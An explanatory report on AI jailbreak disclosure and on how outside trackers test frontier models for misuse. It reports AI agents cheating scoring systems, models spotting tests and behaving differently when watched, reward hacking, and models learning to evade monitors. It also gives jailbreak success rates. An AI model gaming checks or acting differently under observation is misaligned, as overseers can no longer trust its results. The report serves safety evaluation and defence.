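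They also want companies to share jailbreaks with each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already signed a Frontier Model Forum agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how the agreement is used unclear.

In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse independent of any developer. It would accept reports from anyone with a verified identity, grade them by one set of criteria, and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. The companies would have a limited period to repair their systems before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would also release statistics on how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are, and how long each repair takes.

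Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center in the United States has passed reports of software flaws to the affected vendors. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. The tool is at an early stage, and AI companies are free to ignore it.

A clearinghouse could have improved the Fable 5 episode by giving Anthropic and the government the same written report at the same time, with an outsider's grade attached. Instead, Anthropic had to argue against an order based on evidence it had mostly heard about in conversation.

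A waiting period makes sense only if the developer can use it to repair something, and a developer can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI's policy is to report repairable flaws to the developer and share the rest with the wider community so that people can take precautions. Sharing the DeepSeek jailbreak was an easy choice because it was already on social media. Publishing a new and secret jailbreak of a downloadable model would warn the people who run the model but also help anyone who wants to misuse it, and a waiting period wouldn't change that.

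## Do passing results hold up outside the test?

A pre-release test measures one version of a system against a chosen set of attacks. After release, people use the system in other ways, and often use a later version. One way to check a developer's result is to compare it with what outsiders find using different questions. By late 2026, several organisations were publishing such results, some for dozens of models.

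### Three public trackers

Gray Swan runs new models through 17 tests and publishes the results in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December. A week earlier, Oathout and colleagues published the cyber misuse results that Scale AI had collected in September.

| | Frontier Hazard Tracker | Safety Index | Scale's cyber test |
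|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Help with chemical and biological weapons; separate tests of cheating, prompt injection and other conduct | Harms with no legitimate use, including weapons, hacking and self-harm, plus harmless requests on the same subjects | Eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft |
| Attacks | Jailbreaks in single messages and in longer conversations | Four public test sets, and a fifth that applies common jailbreak techniques | 1,849 single messages written by people, using 20 tactics |
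| Models | 54 in the weapons tests | 56 | 6 |
| Headline figure | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average of harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered, with more weight on refusals | Share of prompts that got a usable offensive answer |

Scale used a language model as its judge and counted a reply only if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The Safety Index includes a version of another Scale test, described in *FORTRESS* by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues. In the original test, an automated judge answers four to seven yes-or-no questions written for each prompt, which leaves it less room for interpretation than a general instruction to spot harm.

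Only the Safety Index includes over-blocking in its headline figure, so a model that refused everything would score well on Gray Swan's weapons tests and Scale's test.

### Where the results agree

The testers agree most about broad groups of models. In Scale's test, the open-weight model with the 44% failure rate did far worse than any closed frontier model. Gray Swan's test of cheating shows a similar divide. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they fool the scoring system instead of doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the four open-weight models cheated between 16.6% and 44.1% of the time.

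Results for weapons support the same conclusion. Single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4% and 5.7%. Older models from the two companies had ranked in the same order on FAR.AI's leaderboard in July. Another monitoring project, described in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, also rates the GPT and Claude families as consistently low-risk.

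These results are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Testers who define harm the same way may all overlook the same problem. The Safety Index uses a test from Scale, and both Scale and Gray Swan supported the list of risks that Artificial Analysis published with the index. Gray Swan's own list of general risks is nearly identical.

### Where they differ, and why

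Google's models rank very differently on different Gray Swan tests. The Gemini 4 models cheated between 8.0% and 19.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection. These results are compatible because resisting hidden instructions has little to do with whether a model does its own task honestly. A customer who wants an agent to read incoming email should therefore check the prompt injection results, while one who wants it to write code unsupervised should check the cheating results.

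The number of attempts allowed also affects a model's measured attack success. In a Gray Swan contest in November, 11.4% of attempts against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded. In the firm's prompt injection test, attackers succeeded against the same model 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 11.4% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 84% of the time, so the number of attempts could explain most of the gap, though the attacks also differed.

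Open-weight models may rank low partly because of how testers run them. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters the developers apply, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. This comparison is right for judging the risk from attackers, who can download a model and leave the filters off, but it is unfair to a company that plans to run the same model behind a good classifier.

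Some differences are too small to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% is also uncertain, so the test doesn't show with much confidence that Opus 5.5 cheats less.

### Old attacks and new attackers

Sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Most tracker figures come from attacks that are easier to resist. Scale's prompts are all static. Gray Swan takes attacks for its tests from contests, and an attack that a contestant adapted to one model becomes static when testers replay it against another.

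One-attempt attack success rates understate the danger even from attackers who don't adapt. With ten independent attempts per goal, a one-attempt rate of 2.9% could rise to as much as 25%. Faisal reports that Gray Swan found safeguards were weaker under sustained pressure in its chemical and biological tests.

Failing a static test is stronger evidence about a system's safeguards than passing one. If last year's attacks still work, the safeguards are inadequate, but if those attacks fail, a cleverer attacker might still succeed.

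### Training on the test

A developer can train on a test by accident, because published questions end up in the text that developers collect from the internet. It can also do so on purpose. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, suspects this when every model scores 95% on a benchmark, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A high score alone doesn't prove that a developer trained on the test, since the models may have become that good.

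Testers can check whether a system has learned a test's public prompts by comparing its results on those prompts with its results on private ones. FORTRESS has 1,010 prompts, of which 500 are public. Suppose the prompts were split at random and a model gave harmful answers to about 10% of the private ones. If its rate on the public prompts were more than about four percentage points lower, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The model, or the classifier in front of it, would probably have learned the public prompts.

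A model may also recognise that it is in a test, even if it has never seen the questions. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that models increasingly do this, so evaluators have to guess how the models would behave unobserved. The problem is most serious for tests of a model's own conduct, such as Gray Swan's cheating test. In a jailbreak test, a separate classifier will usually block the same text whether or not the model recognises the test.

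### Changes after the test

Even a perfect test describes a system only as it was on the day of testing. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) measured how models behaved over time. The organisation wrote 542 biology prompts and now sends them to released models repeatedly. A model should refuse some of these prompts for ordinary users and answer the others.

| Model | Measure | Earlier | Later |
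|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Dangerous prompts refused | 46% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | Dangerous prompts refused | 88.5% | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmless and borderline prompts answered | 37.3% | 56.7% |

Grok 4.7 changed within about a month and Opus 5.5 within a week. The share of dangerous prompts that Grok did not refuse rose from 11.5% to about 20%. With a 15% limit, Grok would have passed in early October and failed in early November under the same product name. In all three cases, SecureBio traced the change to blocks applied outside the model, so the developers had probably adjusted their classifiers.

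Some changes are improvements. Opus 5.5 answered many more legitimate questions and still refused about 99% of the dangerous ones. But even an improvement can reverse a ranking. If Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were ranked by a weighted average, with three quarters of the weight on refusing dangerous prompts, Grok 4.7 would have led by about a point in late October because it answered nearly every harmless question. A week later, Opus 5.5 would have led by about four points.

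A product can also change when its owner connects it to something new. If the dealership lets its chatbot read customers' emails, anyone with an email address can attempt prompt injection. The old attack success rate is still correct for the chat window, but it doesn't cover attacks sent by email.

### The version tested and the version sold

Testers and customers may use different configurations from the start. Gray Swan's public contests use models with their safeguards on, while its private contests for developers sometimes use models without them, its chief executive told Fortune. Nusca (2026), in *Gray Swan revamps red-teaming contest for AI agents*, adds that participants in the private contests sign nondisclosure agreements. An attack success rate from one kind of contest can't be substituted for a rate from the other, which is one reason *Mind the Mitigation Gap* asked companies to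 publish results both with and without safeguards.

Scale's test has a gap of this kind. Oathout and colleagues advise testers to attack a model while it works as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, because attackers use it that way, and to have experts examine what it builds. But their 1,849 prompts are single messages. A model that refuses a direct request to write an attack might still assemble one over a long session, in steps that each look like ordinary debugging. The "under 1%" for the two best models is a good result, but it doesn't cover that case.

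### Who gains from the result?

A developer that writes, runs and marks its own test can choose easy goals and give itself the benefit of the doubt on unclear replies. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, complained that developers reported a narrow and idiosyncratic set of safety benchmarks. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. The count doesn't prove that any developer picked the benchmarks that flattered its models, but readers couldn't rule it out. Choosing among many tests after seeing the results has the same effect as retesting until a model passes.

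Outside testers have the opposite temptation, since alarming results attract readers and clients. Oathout and colleagues begin with a week of outages at Microsoft, US airports and several banks, which they call a warning while acknowledging that neither AI nor a cyberattack was to blame. Scale sells red teaming to AI developers and governments. This doesn't make the 44% figure wrong, but it is a reason to check how it was measured before relying on it.

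Testers also depend on the companies they test. Companies give access before release voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side," as Chan told Axios. Some testers now get days instead of weeks, and share a single connection with a capped number of requests. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a company that let outside evaluators publish their findings only after it had reviewed and possibly redacted them. That company lists Gray Swan, FAR.AI and SecureBio among its testers.

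Gray Swan has more ties to AI developers than most evaluators do. It advertises evaluations to them in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, and Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for its October contest. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*, and OpenAI's models lead Gray Swan's cheating test. Faisal reports that the firm funds its own public evaluations and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. The results show no obvious favouritism, since Google's models do well on prompt injection and FAR.AI also found OpenAI's safeguards strong. Still, outsiders can't repeat the tests, because Gray Swan keeps the questions private.

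### Private questions, independent judges and fixed rules

Gray Swan has a good reason for that secrecy, since it keeps the questions out of training data. Artificial Analysis (2026) made a similar choice in November for another of its rankings, the Decision Index, raising the share based on private data from 25% to 45%. It also added 120 questions that it asks in several equivalent wordings, to see whether a model's answers change. Safety testers could reword their prompts in the same way, since a safeguard that has memorised a prompt will often miss a paraphrase.

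Private test questions can be expensive. The testing company EquiStamp was asked to build a cybersecurity benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. Testing a closed model through the developer's own service also reveals the questions to the developer, so testers should replace some of them before the next round.

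Most disputes concern borderline replies, a separate weakness that an independent judge addresses. Judges, including automated ones, should have no stake in the result. The three automated judges in FAR.AI's test all ran on an OpenAI model while scoring an OpenAI system, which made FAR.AI's human check especially valuable.

Rules fixed in advance stop both sides from choosing an interpretation later. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a study of 15 models, suggests three. A company would publish attack success rates for each family of attacks at every release, hold back a release if results get worse in the most important categories, and have people review any model whose rates under two test regimes differ by more than 15 percentage points. The last rule would catch a model with rates of 4% and 22% but miss one with rates of 0.5% and 10%, even though the second rate is 20 times the first. A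 limit on the ratio between the two rates would work better for well-defended systems.

### Optimising for the number

Some critics object to any numerical target. They argue that once a number decides whether a product can launch, people will work to improve that number, and safety may suffer.

The best evidence for this objection comes from training, where a program optimises a score directly. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts a harmless case at OpenAI, in which an automated scorer happened to give higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention them, and later models learned from those replies, until several mentioned creatures excessively. A safety score can go wrong in the same way. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026)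 explains that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The monitor then reports fewer problems partly because it misses more of them.

Defenders of targets reply that unmeasured judgement is harder to check. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) found that company safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. SecureBio, by contrast, could notice the decline in Grok 4.7's refusals because it had figures from October and November to compare.

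The reply is a convincing defence of measuring, but it doesn't make a target safe to optimise. The risk depends on how closely the release test is tied to training. Training may use a score many thousands of times, while a release test may run only a few times, so a model has far less opportunity to learn the test's quirks. The developer loses this advantage if it trains on the test's questions or uses the same judge for training and release testing.

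The dealership can check whether its chatbot's results hold up outside the test by keeping one set of attack goals and one judge out of training entirely. Suppose the attack success rate falls from 6% to 1% on the goals and judge that its engineers work with, but only from 6% to 5% on the reserved ones. Most of the improvement then doesn't carry over beyond the goals and judge used in training, and the chatbot should fail.
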